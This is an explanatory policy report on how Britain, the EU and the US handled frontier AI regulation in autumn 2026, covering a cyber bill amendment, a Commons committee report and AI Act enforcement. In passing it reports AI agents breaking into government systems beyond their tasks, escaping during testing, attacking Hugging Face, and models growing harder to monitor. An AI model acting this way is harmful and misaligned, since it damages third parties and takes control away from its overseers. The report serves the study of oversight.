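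## New safety rules in Britain and enforcement in the EU, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 Britain and the EU moved towards binding rules on frontier AI, while the Trump administration kept its own rules voluntary. In October the British government sought powers to inspect and test AI models that essential services depend on. The European Commission, which had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission was still gathering information in late November, and the British powers were not yet law by early December.

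### Voluntary testing in the United States

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government testing of some frontier models before release, but participation was largely voluntary. According to *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026), supporters of the AI industry had delayed the order and changed it so that government reviews would not hold up new models. The administration later made a second agreement on pre-release testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the companies had promised or what would happen if they broke those promises.

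By September, AI agents had broken into computer systems unrelated to their tasks. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of cyberattacks by American companies' agents on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Some of the attacks happened while developers were testing their models, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). One OpenAI agent got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and months passed before anyone detected and disclosed it.

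Trump defended his approach on 21 September. He dismissed the fear that "AI is going to kill us" and compared it to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. He promised not to stifle the industry's growth and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He said the Department of Justice would "rein things in" if necessary, but did not say under which law or at what point.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued more fully for doing without safety rules. He told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make developers liable for what they build, and he opposed the liability exemption he said they wanted. Former president Barack Obama replied that the United States does not regulate airlines, drugs or food by waiting for people to sue. Liability can make a company more careful when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them. Neither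 condition is certain with frontier AI, since an intrusion may go unnoticed for months and the damage from an epidemic could exceed any company's assets.

The administration's other main argument was competition with China. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said that rival countries with advanced laboratories would not face similar restrictions. Johnson reports that experts still considered the best Chinese models weaker than the American ones, although cheaper Chinese models were sometimes more useful in practice. A strict rule could narrow the American lead, but the agents that alarmed governments in September came from American companies, so China's behaviour was not a reason to leave them unregulated.

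On 29 September the heads of AI companies signed commitments that were only "morally binding". No court or regulator could enforce them, as was also true of the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024.

### Britain's return to legislation

British ministers gave mixed signals about new AI laws in September. Early in the month they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. But Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

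Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said it lacked the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not forbid training itself.

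Narayan's argument also missed the main risk to Britain, which comes from models that companies build abroad. He acknowledged this on 12 October, when he said that the open distribution of increasingly capable models meant Britain could not be "an isolated island". In that speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, but it still did not propose the separate AI bill that Labour had promised in 2024.

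On the same day, Narayan told MPs that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" the AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to the most powerful models before release. According to his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the discussions ran from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new models and that AISI had only just resumed its work, which would mean that AISI had lost access and then regained it.

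That interruption was a strong argument for legal powers, since it showed that AISI's access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. Narayan did not make this argument in his statement. He said that AI agents were becoming more able to act on their own and Britain could not rely solely on developers to judge the risks. The incidents with agents would probably have pushed ministers towards new rules even if AISI had never lost access, so it is hard to say how much American policy contributed.

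In his speech Narayan compared AISI's specialists to the first four factory inspectors, whom Britain appointed in 1833 because earlier laws protecting children in mills had achieved little without enforcement. He wanted to show that laws are not enough without expert institutions. Expert institutions also need legal powers. The inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, but AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, had no right to examine a model.

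### The amendment to the cyber bill

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2025 to update the rules that protect services such as health care, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. A regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also have to report some security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service.

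Ministers tabled the AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers that would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise any company that refused.

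Both descriptions can be right, because a government can write a broad power for a modest purpose. For example, a power to investigate incidents is of little use if the developer can refuse to let investigators examine the model. But a later government could use the same wording more aggressively.

The amendment would reach AI developers through the services that use their models. Smith explains that if an electricity company relied on a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill wherever it was based. The same might apply to the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a British electricity company is using its model, and a Chinese firm with no British office would have little reason to answer a British regulator. In such cases it may be easier to act against the company that uses the model.

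Labour's promised bill would have covered developers of the largest models because of what those models could do. The amendment's test is whether an essential service depends on the model. A small company's product could be covered if hospitals relied on it, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the rules if no essential service used it.

The government intended to cover some of the dangers the allies had discussed at Bletchley. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control over AI systems. They also wanted companies to identify and report near misses. For example, if an agent tried and failed to enter a water company's control system, a report could help other companies stop a more capable agent.

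Ministers left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which they can make under an existing act and Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of compulsory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, which AI counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident. She also said companies would have to monitor their agents, because they cannot report an intrusion they have not noticed. Her employer sells security software and would benefit from such a requirement, but the months of delay in the Medicare case support her point.

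The bill was not yet law in early December. On 24 November the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes. MPs rejected one of them, Lords Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Almost all the votes to reject it came from Labour, so the amendment was very unlikely to be the government's own AI clause. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Even if the two houses then agreed, the government would still have to consult industry and write the regulations.

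### Objections to the amendment

Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the AI clause. Ministers had introduced it at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, and she thought the debate on 26 October would probably be the only real chance to scrutinise it. This is a fair criticism of a clause that leaves so much to ministers. On 12 October Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, but the government tabled the amendment only a week later. The later consultation may correct practical mistakes, but it cannot replace a debate about whether ministers should have the power at all.

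Other critics thought the bill as a whole did too little. In November, a House of Lords committee on national resilience said the bill's scope was limited and asked ministers to widen cyber regulation, as Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The Lords had defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity.

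Smith was also concerned about access to models. No British developer makes general-purpose models, so Britain depends on American and Chinese ones, and companies may delay releases in countries that require tests. Such delays could weaken Britain's cyber defences. Smith gave the example of researchers who had just used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites. Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had also used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

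The risk is real, but Smith's evidence for it is weak. She cites GovAI's figures on delayed releases, but GovAI blamed most of those delays on data protection law. AISI was also testing frontier models in the first five months of 2026, when the four companies in the study delayed no public releases in Britain. But those tests were voluntary, and a company may be less willing to launch on time if a regulator can demand changes. An American order, not British regulation, caused the most serious interruption of 2026, when Fable and Mythos disappeared in June.

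It is unclear how the US government reacted to the amendment. American officials had reason to dislike it, because most of the frontier developers it could apply to were American. But it would be harder for them to call the amendment a trade barrier than to call a tax on American platforms one, because the US government had itself made agreements with developers on testing their models before release.

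### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain needed a much more complete set of rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, said Britain had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee has seven Labour members (including its chair, Liam Byrne), two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It published the report a month after the government tabled the cyber amendment, so it evidently did not think the amendment had solved the problem.

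The committee praised AISI's work but noted that it was not a regulator. Cooperation is voluntary, so companies do not have to give AISI a new model before release, tell it about an incident or act on its findings if their own assessment is more favourable. The MPs thought the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. They identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each.

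To fill the gaps in information, the committee wanted legal powers to obtain access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents. Other gaps concern control, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Narayan told developers in October not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law let him stop a release.

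The committee also wanted more control over what developers do before release. A company may use a new model internally for months, and an agent can escape from a test before it goes on sale. "Irreversible release" means publishing a model's weights, which the developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them. The last two gaps concern compensation for people harmed by AI and protection for employees who report dangers.

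EU law already deals with several of these problems. The table compares the gaps the committee identified with the AI Act and the code of practice for developers of the most powerful models.

| Gap in British law | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | The code names four main dangers, but developers set their own thresholds |
| Legal powers for access to models | The Commission can demand access in order to evaluate a model |
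| Independent verification of safety claims | Partial; developers still do much of the assessment themselves |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Limited, because the Act is mainly about models on the market |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers that sign the code send the AI Office a safety report at about the time of release |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Developers must report serious incidents |
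| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | The main safety duties also cover open-weight models with systemic risk |
| Liability and compensation | Product liability law covers software, but the Commission withdrew its AI liability directive |
| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the Act |

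The MPs thought Britain might need to combine five approaches rather than simply copy the AI Act: targeted laws on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. With a general duty to prevent harm, Parliament would not have to predict each new danger, but developers would know less about what the law required of them until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

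The committee argued that safety rules would help the economy because people and companies will not adopt AI they do not trust. In Paris, European leaders had made the same argument about trust. The committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. Those estimates cover what Britain could gain from using AI but do not measure whether stricter rules would lead people to use more of it.

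Legal powers would not completely protect AISI from American decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models were based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A legal duty to submit to tests might help a developer refuse an informal American request to keep a model from AISI. But if the American government issued a binding order, the developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

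### Enforcement of the AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, at first only against models released since those duties began a year earlier. It can first ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and as a last resort to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for breaching its duties, giving misleading information or refusing access.

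The Commission began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, which would make it harder for developers to show that their safeguards work.

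Both companies had signed the code of practice, in which developers promise to report serious incidents within fixed periods, so the Commission should be able to compare their answers with what they had already reported. But some agents had escaped during testing, and the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the EU market. It is therefore less clear what a developer must report when an unreleased model attacks a European computer from a laboratory in California.

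Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further. The signatories included two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the risks had changed sharply during 2026, because Mythos and similar models could carry out dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems had attacked European computers in loss-of-control incidents. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market.

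The signatories' most important point is probably about verification. They said the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, such as the computing power they used or their test results. A regulator that cannot check these claims may learn that one is false only after an accident. The signatories therefore wanted the EU to develop its own ability to check them. The British committee found the same weakness in Britain, where Narayan had promised to explore whether the country's expertise in computer hardware could help.

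The letter's case for moving quickly to penalties is weaker. The Commission had held its powers for less than four months, and a fine based on incomplete evidence could fail in court and discourage later cases. But if the Commission only ever asks questions, developers may conclude that they will not be penalized for breaking the rules. Its treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early sign of how it intends to use the Act.

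It is also unclear whether the American government objected to the Commission's questions. The questions concerned two American companies, and came while Washington was refusing to lower its steel tariffs because of another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. But asking for information carried little political risk, because the incidents had made headlines around the world. An order to withdraw an American model, or a fine of several hundred million euros, would be a much better test of whether trade threats affect how the Commission enforces the AI Act.

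Work on the postponed part of the Act continued more slowly. In November the Commission was asking for comments on a draft form that some organisations will use to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights. Comments are due by 15 January 2027, and the duty to complete the assessment starts in December 2027.

### Proposals for a global agreement

After the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed to the Democrats' victory. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, European officials hoped that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance of AI,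 but that it would take time.

Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that AI incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Her example was an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An American company had made the agents, but they could cause damage in any country connected to the internet, so no government could deal with the problem by regulating only its own developers.

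The American response to the EU's proposal is better documented than the response to the British and European rules. The EU had so far failed to persuade Trump, and his officials had repeatedly said that they "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The elections did not change who conducts American foreign policy. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and pass domestic laws, which Trump can veto, but it cannot negotiate an agreement with the EU. A treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. European officials may therefore gain more from new American laws on AI than from a pact, at least until Trump leaves office in January 2029.

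The signatories of the open letter asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks and agree on common standards, but it cannot force its members to adopt them. If the new board worked the same way, it could collect incident reports and compare national rules but would have no direct authority over companies, which should make it easier for governments to accept.

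The United States was still likely to oppose a board of existing regulators. It had just persuaded the G20, including Canada, to accept principles that discourage new AI regulators. The board might not break those principles, but Washington could easily argue that it went against their intent.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, after the United States. In his first speech to a Labour conference as leader, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code" covering its benefits and risks, Breese reports. He did not say whether the code would be binding. Narayan said on the day of his October speech that AISI would publish an initial list of areas where it wanted progress on technical standards. Technical standards are the least controversial part of the agenda, since American officials continued to work with the allies on testing methods.

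The Commons committee was considering a more ambitious measure, a global convention on AI safety and security. Alongside its report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027. A convention would legally bind the states that ratified it, unlike the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. A new government could not abandon it simply by losing interest, as it could with a code. But conventions usually take years to negotiate, and the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could keep even a mention of one out of the leaders' final text.

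The allies could write a convention among themselves and let Washington join later. They could still require American developers to follow its rules when selling to their citizens. But like the cooperation among democracies that Macron proposed in Évian, the convention would do little about Chinese open-weight models. The G20 includes both China and the United States, so it is a better place than the G7 to discuss such models, but agreement would be much harder to reach there.
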